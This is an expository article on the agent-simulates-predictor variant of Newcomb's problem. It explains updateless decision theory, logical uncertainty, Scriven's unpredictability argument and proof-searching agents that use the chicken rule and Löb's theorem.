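# The agent-simulates-predictor problem and the limits of updateless reasoning

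## Newcomb's problem and updateless decision theory

The agent-simulates-predictor problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences. It is a version of Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor either puts money in a box or leaves it empty, depending on what it expects the agent to do. In this version, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction before choosing. Surprisingly, this extra power can leave the agent worse off. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory meant to do well against predictors, gets $1,000 where a simpler agent would get $1,000,000. The explanation depends on the difference between not knowing how a coin landed and not having finished a calculation, and it starts with the original problem, in which UDT does well.

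### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already made its prediction and left, having put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected the agent to one-box. In Nozick's version, the predictor has been right so often that its next prediction will almost certainly be right too. In Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), it has been right 99% of the time.

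| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two main schools of decision theory disagree about this case, although both rank actions by expected utility, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. An agent that follows evidential decision theory asks how good the news would be if it learned that it had taken a given action. One-boxing would be strong evidence that the opaque box is full, so its expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing would be equally strong evidence that the box is empty, so its expected payoff is only 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, and the agent one-boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that causal decision theory takes the dependence of outcomes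 on acts to be causal rather than merely evidential. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in the box. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any p, so an agent that follows causal decision theory two-boxes. Because the predictor has usually foreseen this choice and left the opaque box empty, the agent usually receives only $1,000.

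The disagreement arises even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these payoffs, and a predictor equally accurate about both choices, evidential reasoning favours one-boxing if the accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

Newcomb's problem can be posed without a predictor. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that it has the same structure as a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, two players who reason in exactly the same way in separate rooms. Yudkowsky and Soares give the twins the same four payoffs as in Newcomb's problem. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator receives nothing. A causal agent defects because its choice has no effect on what happens in the other room, and its twin defects for the same reason. The comparison is useful because a good predictor's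 model of the agent is something like the agent's twin.

### Choosing a policy under the prior

UDT began with *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai on the discussion forum LessWrong. Dai took the standpoint of a decision algorithm that can access its own source code and must return an output for any input it receives. In this picture, the world is a larger program that runs the algorithm, perhaps in several places. The algorithm's choice of output therefore determines what the larger program does wherever it runs the algorithm or any other code that logically must give the same result.

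In its mature form the theory works as follows. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each world it might inhabit, fixed before any observation. It then considers its policies. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, so an agent with two actions and ten possible observations has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. For each policy π the agent works out how well things would go in each world w if it followed π, weights the results by the prior, and adds them up:

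`EU(π) = Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π)`

Here P(w) is the prior probability of world w, and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w when the agent follows π. The agent adopts the policy with the largest total, then takes the action that this policy assigns to its observation. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent never updates P(w) on what it observes.

Updateless reasoning can give odd results, as in a case known as counterfactual mugging. In the version given in *UDT1.01* (2024), the opening post of a series on making the theory computable, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $10. On heads it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $10 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the $10. An agent that updates on this stops considering the heads world and keeps the money. But under the prior, the policy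 of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, so a UDT agent pays. It uses the observation to identify which part of its policy applies, while still giving weight to the world in which the coin landed heads.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent should pay even in a world where it can get nothing back. An agent that chooses among policies can always choose the one that copies an updating agent, observation by observation, but an updating agent cannot always copy the best policy. The policy-chooser therefore does at least as well, judged from the prior. Because the comparison relies on the prior, the argument can make a policy no better than the prior from which the agent chose it.

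Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, did not yet choose whole policies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the two versions in full. In UDT 1.0 the agent receives an input X and returns the output Y that maximises

`EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)`

where E ranges over the complete histories that the worlds might have, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability the agent gives to history E on the supposition that it returns Y when it receives X. In UDT 1.1 the agent puts the input aside and ranks its policies first, by

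`EU(π) = Σ_E M(π, E) · U(E)`

and then applies the winner to X. This is the earlier formula in a more general dress: M combines the prior over worlds with the agent's estimate of what each world would do, given the policy.

Dai made the change in February 2010 because he had found a small case that defeats UDT 1.0. Someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy, knowing its number, must pick A or B without talking to the other. If the picks differ, each copy gets $10; if they match, neither gets anything. Copy 1 considers returning A and asks what this implies about copy 2. Suppose it implies that copy 2 returns A as well. Then, by symmetry, B goes with B, and both options look worthless. Suppose instead it implies that copy 2 returns B. Then both options look worth $10 and copy 1 may as well take A, but copy 2 reasons in the same way, takes A, and they get nothing. An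 agent running UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and sees that "A if I am 1, B if I am 2" earns the money, as does its mirror image. Both copies break the tie in the same way, and the picks differ. (A later variant, UDT 2, also lets the agent decide how long to think before it settles on a policy.)

The two versions agree in Newcomb's problem because the agent has only one possible observation, the pair of boxes in front of it, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action.

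Choosing a policy is not enough by itself to win the million. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal agent which fixes its policy at some moment does well in problems that begin after that moment, but still does badly in those that began before it. If the predictor read the agent's source code last year, a causal agent treats the prediction as settled and two-boxes, even if it chooses a policy. UDT therefore also has the agent suppose, when it considers one-boxing, that its algorithm returns "one-box" everywhere, including inside the predictor's model. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, but anyone who imagines the first returning a different answer to 6288 + 1048 should imagine the second's answer changing too.

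Such suppositions are hard to make precise because they concern what would follow if a fixed program returned something that it does not return. Some formal agents search for proofs about what each action implies. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no fully satisfactory account, and Demski and Garrabrant still listed the problem as open in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory is a close relative of UDT. Its agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and determines which output would yield the best outcome.

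### Coins and digits of pi

The worked examples above involve uncertainty about which world the agent is in, and the standard case is a coin toss. How a coin landed under a cup is an empirical fact, and the agent has to look because nothing it already knows settles the question. An agent can also be uncertain about a logical fact, such as whether the trillionth decimal digit of pi is even. The definition of pi settles this, and an agent that knows the definition needs only time to compute the digit. Until it has done so, it has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about something that follows from what it already knows, and it might reasonably accept even odds on the digit, just as it would on the coin.

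Standard probability theory does not allow those even odds. Its axioms require a statement that follows from the agent's premises to be at least as probable as those premises taken together. An agent that is sure of the definition of pi must therefore give "the digit is even" a probability of either 1 or 0, even before it calculates anything. This idealisation, in which the agent already knows everything its premises imply, is called logical omniscience. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a video-game player, Alexei, who can hold a whole game in his mind. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of button presses will bring up on the screen. He learns only by ruling out games, so thinking longer never changes his beliefs.

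The idealisation is harmless for many purposes, but it fits UDT badly. With a coin, the prior contains a heads world and a tails world, both coherent, and a policy can provide for each. With the digit of pi, one of the two "worlds" is contradictory because it gives pi a digit that pi does not have, and it is far from obvious what probability such a world should get or what would happen in it. Dai acknowledged this difficulty in his first post, where he granted that the agent is not logically omniscient, left the estimation of consequences to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", and treated how that subroutine would work as an open problem. The M in McAllister's formulas is a placeholder for the same subroutine. A decade later, Demski and Garrabrant still considered it an open problem to combine UDT, which they regard as very Bayesian, with the study of logical uncertainty, which is much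 less so.

The difficulty affects Newcomb's problem because a prediction can be a logical fact. Suppose the predictor is a deterministic program, and the agent knows both this program and its own source code. The program's output when it examines that source code then follows from what the agent knows, just as the digit of pi does. The agent's own choice follows too, which makes full logical omniscience an awkward assumption for any theory of choice. An agent certain that it will one-box gives two-boxing a probability of zero, so calculating its expected payoff conditional on two-boxing requires dividing zero by zero.

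### When the prediction is out of reach

In the ordinary form of Newcomb's problem, the agent does not know what the predictor has predicted. It cannot open the box, and it cannot carry out the predictor's calculation, either because it does not know the details or because the calculation is too long. It has only a prior belief that the predictor models agents like itself and gets them right 99% of the time.

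The world can be written as a program in Dai's style. The predictor first runs its model of the agent, then fills the opaque box if the model one-boxes and leaves it empty otherwise. Later the agent's own algorithm runs, the agent takes what the algorithm selects, and the program adds up the money. The algorithm therefore appears twice, once in the predictor's model and once in the agent, and the agent evaluates each policy by assuming the same output in both places. If the model is faithful, one-boxing brings $1,000,000 and two-boxing brings $1,000. The other two payoffs in the table, $0 and $1,001,000, arise only when the model and the agent choose differently, which has a prior probability of 1%. The expected payoffs are therefore $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

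These figures are the same as the evidential agent's, but the two agents reach them differently. The UDT agent asks what would follow if its algorithm returned a given output, while the evidential agent asks what its action would be evidence of. The UDT agent one-boxes, and an accurate predictor will have filled the box. By the time the agent chooses, it has neither seen nor calculated anything that bears on the contents of the opaque box. Its beliefs about the box, supposing either choice, are still those it held under its prior, so following the policy does not require it to disregard anything it has learned.

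## What happens when the agent can simulate its predictor

In April 2010 the computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can carry out the predictor's calculation. Vladimir Slepnev, another contributor to the early work on UDT, posted the problem on LessWrong in May 2011 as a sample of the discussion on a decision theory mailing list. Drescher commented that he had distilled it from prisoner's dilemmas with a similar difficulty, which Wei Dai and others had already discussed.

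In Drescher's version, the predictor relies on a high-level understanding of the agent's decision theory and of how much the agent can compute, rather than on a detailed simulation of the agent. The agent runs UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full before choosing, though the predictor need not be weak in absolute terms. The boxes and payoffs stay the same.

### The argument for two-boxing

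The agent's reasoning, and the predictor's reasoning about the agent, go as follows.

1. The predictor is a deterministic program that the agent can run. Before it chooses, the agent therefore knows what the predictor expected.
2. The agent gives this result a probability of 1, since the result follows from facts that the agent already has.
3. Supposing that it one-boxes, or that it two-boxes, leaves this probability at 1. The opaque box has the same contents under both suppositions.
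4. With the contents the same, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so the agent two-boxes.
5. The predictor knows that the agent runs UDT and will simulate it. It can follow the same reasoning, conclude that the agent will two-box, and leave the opaque box empty.

The claim that a probability of 1 cannot move is a short piece of probability theory. Let F be the statement that the opaque box is full, and let A be any action with a probability above zero. If P(F) = 1, no probability is left over for A happening without F, so

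`P(F | A) = P(F and A) / P(A) = P(A) / P(A) = 1`

By the same reasoning, if the agent is certain that the box is empty, P(F | A) is 0 for every A. For an agent that conditions on its actions, the advantage of one-boxing over two-boxing is

`$1,000,000 × [P(F | one-box) − P(F | two-box)] − $1,000`

With a 99% accurate predictor and no simulation, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 if the agent one-boxes and 0.01 if it two-boxes. That difference of 0.98 gives one-boxing an expected payoff $979,000 higher than two-boxing. Once the agent has run the simulation, the difference is zero, and one-boxing yields $1,000 less.

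The agent two-boxes whatever its simulation shows. If the predictor expected one-boxing, the opaque box is full, and the agent gets $1,001,000 by two-boxing instead of $1,000,000 by one-boxing. If the predictor expected two-boxing, the opaque box is empty, and the agent gets $1,000 by two-boxing instead of nothing. Only the second case occurs, because the predictor foresees that the agent will two-box either way. The agent accurately simulates this correct prediction, two-boxes, and collects $1,000.

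Drescher argued that a different decision theory would do better here, provided that the predictor can deduce that an agent using that theory will one-box.

| How the agent chooses | What the predictor concludes | Opaque box | The agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the simulated prediction as settled, then picks the better action | It will two-box | Empty | $1,000 |
| One-boxes whatever the simulation shows, and the predictor can tell | It will one-box | Full | $1,000,000 |
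| One-boxes whatever the simulation shows, but the predictor takes it for an ordinary UDT agent | It will two-box | Empty | $0 |

The agent that predictably ignores its simulation ends up with $999,000 more than the UDT agent by turning down $1,000 when it knows that the opaque box is full. No agent whose choice the predictor foresees can get the full $1,001,000.

The argument depends on the agent being certain, or very nearly certain, of what the predictor predicted. Suppose the simulation has a 1% chance of reporting the wrong result, whatever the agent does, and it reports an empty box. The agent still believes the predictor is right 99% of the time. Conditional on one-boxing, the predictor's record is 99-to-1 evidence for a full box and the simulation is 99-to-1 evidence for an empty one, so the probability that the box is full is one half. Conditional on two-boxing, both are evidence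 for an empty box, and the probability that it is full is about 0.0001. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing about $1,100, so the agent one-boxes. Two-boxing is worth more only if the simulation errs less than about once in 100,000 runs. A deterministic program on good hardware is easily that reliable, so an agent that can simulate its predictor almost perfectly can do worse than one whose simulation is less accurate.

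The agent must also remain unsure whether the prediction is correct. If it were certain of that too, it could infer from "the predictor expected two-boxing" that it will two-box. One-boxing would then have a probability of zero, and its expected payoff would be undefined. Soares and Fallenstein consider repairing such cases by making the agent uncertain about how it will act, but they find the repair unsatisfactory, and it would not help here anyway. If a cosmic ray occasionally hit the agent's circuits and made it one-box, to use one of their examples, one-boxing would have a small positive probability. But the ray would strike after the predictor had finished, so the box would still be empty and the comparison would still favour two-boxing.

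### Updating on a mathematical fact

The agent's mistake is to assign the prediction a probability of 1 before comparing its options. This doesn't violate UDT as stated, because the agent has observed nothing that bears on the box. It has only calculated, which a UDT agent must do to work out what each policy would lead to.

In UDT 1.1, the problem arises in M, the agent's estimate of how each world would unfold given a policy. The prediction is the output of a fixed program, so once the agent has computed it, the same output appears in every world that contains this predictor. In counterfactual mugging, the agent still includes the heads world in its sum after the coin has landed tails, but here worlds with the opposite prediction are excluded before the agent evaluates any policy. This happens because the agent, though updateless about its observations, has already updated on the predictor's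 output, which is a mathematical fact.

Knowing the prediction would do no harm if the agent could not run the predictor and instead heard the prediction from a trustworthy messenger. The message would count as an observation, and each policy would assign an action to each possible message. Judged from the prior, with a predictor that foresees the agent's policy, one-boxing whatever the messenger reports is worth $1,000,000, and two-boxing whatever the messenger reports is worth $1,000. The agent would therefore one-box even after hearing that the box was full, and would receive $1,000,000.

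UDT usually connects the agent's choice with the prediction by supposing that the agent and the predictor's model of it give the same output. This fails here too, because Drescher's predictor applies general reasoning to a description of the agent and does not run a second instance whose output the agent could suppose to be different. Ideally, the agent would see that if its algorithm one-boxed, sound reasoning about the algorithm would have reached a different conclusion. By the time it considers this, however, it has already worked out what the conclusion is. To avoid the loss, it would have to be logically updateless, which means choosing as if it did not yet know certain results of its own computations.

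### How a weaker predictor can be right

The predictor can foresee the choice of an agent that it could not simulate, because knowing what a program will return often takes far less work than running it. Anyone who has checked a sorting program knows that it will put a billion numbers in ascending order, without having to sort them. This kind of prediction uses a general property of the program instead of tracing its steps. Soares and Fallenstein similarly argue that an artificial agent's programmers, who know its inner workings, might predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them, although none of them is a copy of it.

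Drescher's predictor can reason by cases. Whether it predicts one-boxing or two-boxing, the agent will find this out, treat it as settled and two-box to get the extra $1,000. Both cases lead to the same action, so the predictor does not need to know its own verdict in advance. The argument does not get longer as the agent gets more powerful. The predictor only has to know the agent's decision theory and that the agent has enough computing power to finish the simulation.

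A predictor that tried to simulate the agent step by step would do worse, because the agent's run includes a run of the predictor, which would include a run of the agent, and so on without end. The short argument avoids this regress because only the agent runs a simulation.

When Slepnev posted the problem, one reader objected that it contradicts itself. We work out what the predictor does by assuming that it foresees the agent's choice, but we work out what the agent does by assuming that the prediction stays the same whatever the agent chooses. The predictor therefore seems both to predict correctly and to fail to do so.

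The predictor makes no mistake in the events that actually take place. It expects two-boxing, the agent learns this by simulating it, and the agent two-boxes. The story seems contradictory because a designer and the agent make different comparisons. A designer can compare what the predictor would conclude about different source code, and a program that plainly one-boxes gets a full box. The agent's source code is already given, so the predictor's verdict on it is fixed, and the agent compares two actions against that verdict. When it considers one-boxing, it imagines a world in which the predictor is wrong. That world never occurs and may be a bad guide to choice, but the story does not assume that it is real. Formal versions of the problem confirm that the story is consistent by specifying an agent and a predictor that behave this way.

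### Doing the opposite of a known prediction

An agent that knows the prediction could also set out to falsify it. Philosophers had examined this possibility before Nozick published Newcomb's problem. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described a "contrapredictive" chooser, who cares more about surprising the predictor than about any difference in value between the alternatives. Such a chooser might pick at random among n alternatives, but the predictor would still have a 1 in n chance of being right. The chooser does better by working out the prediction from the predictor's own information and then doing something else.

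Scriven drew from this a proof that some choices cannot be predicted. Suppose the chooser knows what information the predictor has and can calculate its consequences before having to choose. Suppose also that this information correctly implies which alternative the chooser will take. The chooser would make the same inference and take a different alternative, so the implication would be false after all. The information must therefore imply either no prediction or a wrong one. A third party watching both of them cannot predict the choice either, if the chooser also wants to surprise the third party and knows what the third party knows. Scriven did not restrict the result to people, remarking that the motive would be "a simple matter to program" into a computer.

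In 1966 Lewis and Richardson replied, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, that the proof relies on a hidden premise. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor has enough computing time to finish its prediction, and it occurs only if the chooser, whom they call the avoider, has enough time to duplicate that prediction. But the time each needs depends on how much calculation the other does. Scriven assumed that some pair of computing times would let both finish, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe this. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns the prediction and so can't deliberately defeat it. The predictor has to guess if only the avoider finishes.

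On their account, a powerful enough predictor can predict any given avoider, and a powerful enough avoider can evade any given predictor. It does not follow that there is an avoider whom no predictor could predict, which is what Scriven wanted to show. Giving the avoider as much time as it needs does not help, because the predictor can have unlimited time too, and then neither ever stops unless both can finish after all. They also considered the suggestion that the predictor should make a prediction and then reverse it. However many times the predictor does this, the avoider duplicates the final prediction and violates it.

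In Drescher's problem, both parties do finish and get the right answer, because the UDT agent is not an avoider. An avoider does the opposite of whatever the predictor expects, so reasoning by cases can't determine its choice. The UDT agent makes the same choice whichever prediction was made, so a short argument is enough to determine it. The agent also lacks Scriven's motive for falsifying predictions, since falsifying a prediction of one-boxing would gain it $1,000 but falsifying a prediction of two-boxing would cost it $1,000.

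Whether defiance pays as a policy depends on what the predictor does when it cannot reach a verdict, which Drescher did not specify. A defiant agent gets the top payoff of $1,001,000 if it two-boxes after the predictor has expected one-boxing. In the later formal versions, a predictor that cannot reach a verdict leaves the box empty, so the defiant agent gets $1,000 at best. If the predictor instead chose by coin toss and the agent could learn the result, the agent would receive $1,001,000 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of $500,500. That is far more than the UDT agent gets, but only about half of what a predictable one-boxer gets.

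Acting at random does not beat predictable one-boxing. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Aaronson considered an agent that one-boxes with probability p, facing a predictor that knows p and fills the opaque box with the same probability. The agent's expected payoff is $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 1.

### Could the agent be the simulation?

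Aaronson mainly wanted to defend one-boxing without supposing that a choice can affect the past. He imagines someone who recalls the names of a summer camp, a counsellor and a candy bar, counts 27 letters in them, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor that can foresee this choice has to reproduce the memories behind it. Aaronson concludes that it must be running a simulation detailed enough to amount to a second copy of the person. Neither copy can tell which one it is, and if the chooser is the simulated copy, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box.

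The statistician Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, independently reached the same conclusion. He used it to answer an argument by Nozick for two-boxing, that a friend who could see into both boxes would advise taking both. Neal replies that a chooser inside the simulation may have no such friend, and that a friend who understood the situation would advise one-boxing. His reply assumes that the chooser wants the real person to have the money, or wants it to go to a cause that both the simulated and the real person care about.

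*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a numerical example. Suppose a causal agent assigns equal probability to being the real agent and to being the simulation. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more than two-boxing if the agent is the simulation, and $1,000 less if it is real. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. With these payoffs, one-boxing is better whenever the probability of being the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001.

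In Drescher's problem the agent has no grounds for even that much doubt. It has been through the predictor's whole calculation, so it can confirm that the predictor runs no copy of it. The predictor could not run a faithful copy, because the agent's own run includes a complete run of the predictor followed by the comparison of the two actions. A step-by-step copy would therefore need more steps than the predictor takes. An agent that has finished its simulation and is ready to choose can conclude that it is the real one. Like Nozick's friend, it then knows what both boxes contain.

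Aaronson could answer that anything able to predict an agent's behaviour counts as another instance of that agent, which is how he defines "you". Wolfgang, a commenter on his post, doubted this because the predictor has to forecast only one choice. He added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether a person knew and accepted it. Drescher's predictor works in much this way, identifying the agent's decision theory and inferring the choice without reproducing anything else about the agent. Aaronson replied to Wolfgang that people can base the choice on any memory they like, so foreseeing it requires foreseeing everything about them. This has some force for people, but a UDT agent's choice in this problem depends on a comparison of payoffs that anyone can carry out. Neal asked anyone who believes in accurate prediction without simulation to give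 at least a hint of how it would work. Drescher's argument by cases shows how it can work when the agent's decision theory is known.

Cooper and colleagues suggest a way to do without a literal simulation. If a prediction is sure to match what the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat the prediction as if it were a copy of itself, and give some probability to being an entity in the predictor's mind. Their method starts from a "dependence function", which describes how the agent believes the predictor's behaviour varies with the agent's policy. They use this function to work out how much probability the agent should give to being somewhere other than in the real problem. For an agent that has already computed the prediction, the function is flat, because the agent believes the prediction is the same under every policy. A flat function contains no dependence for simulated copies to explain,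 and judged by that function, even the policy that looks best in advance is to two-box.

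## Agents that decide by searching for proofs

The same failure appears in agents that use no probabilities. Contributors to UDT wrote these agents as programs that search for mathematical proofs about their own choices. Dai had left the "mathematical intuition subroutine" unspecified, and using a proof search in its place makes it possible to prove what such an agent does against a particular predictor.

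Each agent works in a formal theory, which is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. A proof is a finite string of symbols that a computer can check, so a program can search for proofs by trying every string in order of length. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard theory of the whole numbers, and because programs can be coded as numbers, it can also express statements about what programs do. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is stronger and proves that PA is sound, meaning that PA proves nothing false. PA cannot prove this about itself, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent theory of this kind cannot even prove that it is free of contradictions.

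### Acting on the best provable payoff

The agent's program, A, returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. A second program, U, describes the world and returns the payoff in dollars. The agent has the source code of both and decides as follows.

1. It looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, the highest payoff in the problem. Such a proof ends in a statement of the form "if A() = a, then U() = 1,001,000".
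2. If it finds one, it stops searching and takes that action.
3. Otherwise it repeats the search for $1,000,000, then for $1,000, then for $0.
4. If every search fails, it two-boxes.

In ordinary Newcomb, the world program calls the agent twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice:

```
prediction = A()
opaque_box = 1000000 if prediction is 1, else 0
choice = A()
payoff = opaque_box if choice is 1, else opaque_box + 1000
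```

Both calls return the same answer, so this code alone implies that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000, however A works. The agent first searches for a proof that some action leads to $1,001,000. This search fails, because if it found such a proof, the agent would take that action and receive a different amount, and the theory would have proved something false. The second search finds the proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, so the agent one-boxes.

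The agent can still succeed if the predictor runs a differently written program, as long as the agent's theory proves that the two programs give the same output.

This agent returns only one of its two answers, so much of what it proves is about things that never happen. *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, a post on an early agent of this type, explains why this need not mislead it. The agent acts on the theorem with the highest payoff, which makes that theorem's "if" clause true, so its "then" clause must be true as well. The theorems with lower payoffs may have false "if" clauses, but the agent does not act on them.

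### Spurious proofs

That protection depends on the order of the search. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the agent's theory proves that the agent will not take some action, it also proves that the action leads to $0, to a million dollars and to any other payoff. Such a proof is valid but is called spurious, because it gives no information about what the action would bring.

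An agent can go wrong in a choice between $5 and $10 where there is no predictor and it gets the amount it picks. *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes an agent that looks for a provable payoff for each action, keeps the first one it finds, and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Suppose that for taking $5 it first tries to prove a payoff of $5, that for taking $10 it first tries to prove a payoff of $0, and that it knows this about itself. PA then supports the following argument.

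1. Taking the $5 leads to $5, and the agent will find the proof of this.
2. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5. Then PA also proves that it does not take the $10.
3. PA therefore proves that taking the $10 leads to $0, because the "if" clause is false. The agent checks $0 first, so this is the figure it keeps.
4. The agent compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.

The argument establishes that if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, then the agent does take the $5. Löb's theorem states that whenever PA proves "if PA proves P, then P", PA also proves P. PA therefore proves that the agent takes the $5 and, since PA is sound, the agent does so. The agent rejects the $10 even though nothing about it makes it a bad choice, and the proof that leads the agent to reject it holds only because the agent does so.

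The argument works only if the agent knows the search order. If the agent knew only that a proof of the $0 figure existed, it could not conclude that it would find that proof before the proof of the correct figure. Without this requirement, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

An outsider can cause the same failure by choosing which proof the agent sees. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, the agent acts on any valid proof that one action pays a certain amount and that the alternatives pay no more. A separate program searches for a proof that action 1 pays 5 and that the alternative pays at most 5, although the alternative would pay 10. If such a proof exists, the program finds it, the agent takes action 1, and the claim about the alternative is true because the agent does not take it. Löb's theorem then guarantees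 that the proof exists, so the agent gets 5 instead of 10 even though it checked the proof correctly.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov, another early contributor to UDT, proposed a remedy in 2011. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether its theory proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action. Nesov put the rule as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity", and it became known as playing chicken with the universe. A sound theory cannot prove that the agent will avoid an action, because the agent would then take it and make the theorem false. The rule therefore rules out spurious proofs that rely on such theorems.

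The rule is easiest to analyse if the agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no ordinary program can do this in general. The agent can learn whether a statement is provable by asking the oracle whether a program that searches for a proof of it would ever find one. Slepnev (2011) built such an agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, using an idea that he credited to Nesov and himself. The agent first applies the chicken rule, then looks for a provable payoff for each action. If every action has one, the agent takes the action with the highest payoff. Otherwise, it gives up.

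Slepnev proved that this agent one-boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. The code of U is enough to prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000, and no other payoff is provable for either action. If the theory also proved that one-boxing leads to $42, for example, it would prove that the agent does not one-box, since one-boxing cannot have two payoffs. The chicken rule would then make the agent one-box, so the theory would be unsound. The agent therefore compares the two correct payoffs and one-boxes.

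The oracle also removes the need to choose when to stop searching. An earlier agent looked only at proofs up to a fixed length, but nothing in the world program determines what that length should be. An agent that searches without a limit and acts on the first proof it finds may find a spurious proof before the real one. *A model of UDT without proof limits* describes a different approach for agents without an oracle, in which the agent accepts the first proof it finds about an action's payoff and then uses the chicken rule to rule out rival proofs of similar length.

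Searching from the highest payoff down has the same effect as playing chicken. In Benson-Tilsen's model, if PA proves that the agent will not take an action, it proves every payoff for that action, so the agent keeps whichever payoff it checks first. If it checks the highest payoff in the problem first, it takes an action that PA has proved it will not take, which is impossible if PA is sound. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other search order guarantees the best available payoff. If the agent checks a lower payoff first for some action, there is a world in which that action is best and the agent never takes it.

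Benson-Tilsen was not fully satisfied with the remedy, because the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The rule is hard to extend to agents that use probabilities, because taking any action with a probability of exactly zero may only raise that probability to something infinitely small.

The guarantee is also limited to worlds in which the payoff depends only on the agent's action, not on how the agent arrived at it. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that reasons about the agent's code can break this condition, because it may predict what one program does but fail to predict another that does the same thing.

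The chicken rule prevents the agent's theory from proving what the agent will do, but a stronger theory can prove it. Slepnev's proof that the agent one-boxes assumes that the agent's theory is sound, which that theory cannot prove. A predictor with stronger axioms could use the same proof to know the agent's choice in advance, even if the agent had far more time to compute.

### An agent with stronger axioms than its predictor

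In 2015 the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire used this difference to construct two versions of Newcomb's problem. In each version, one party has the stronger axioms and the other can search through more proofs. The agent one-boxes in one version and two-boxes in the other. Both results depend on the following lemma.

Let A be a program that always returns 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that A stops within some stated number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of

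`A() = 1 if and only if PA proves that A() = 1`

If PA proves that A() = 1, then A() = 1, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. Conversely, if A() returns 1, its run is finite, so PA has a proof of the result that follows the run step by step.

The PA proof may be very long, because the obvious method writes out the program's memory after each step, which can take on the order of N² symbols for a run of N steps. The ZFC proof is much shorter because it only has to show that such a PA proof exists. Its length grows roughly with the number of digits in N, which is only seven for a million. A search through all proofs of up to N symbols takes far more than N steps, but a short formula can still give an upper limit on the number of steps.

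In the first version, the agent searches all ZFC proofs of up to N symbols, checking for the highest payoff first. The predictor searches all PA proofs, with no limit on length, for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes. It stops at the first one it finds and fills the opaque box only if that proof shows that the agent one-boxes. If it found neither, it would leave the box empty. For a large enough N, the agent gets the million.

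1. By the lemma, ZFC has a short proof that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does.
2. Suppose that the agent one-boxes. Then PA proves this, and since PA is consistent, it does not also prove that the agent two-boxes. The predictor therefore finds a proof of one-boxing and fills the box.
3. This reasoning is itself a short ZFC proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000.
4. The agent's search for $1,001,000 fails. If it found a proof that two-boxing leads to that sum, it would two-box. PA would prove this, the predictor would leave the box empty, and the agent would receive $1,000. One-boxing can never bring more than $1,000,000, so a proof that it leads to $1,001,000 would be false too.
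5. In the search for $1,000,000, the agent finds the proof from step 3 and one-boxes. It could not have found a proof that two-boxing leads to $1,000,000, because acting on that proof would also have made it false.
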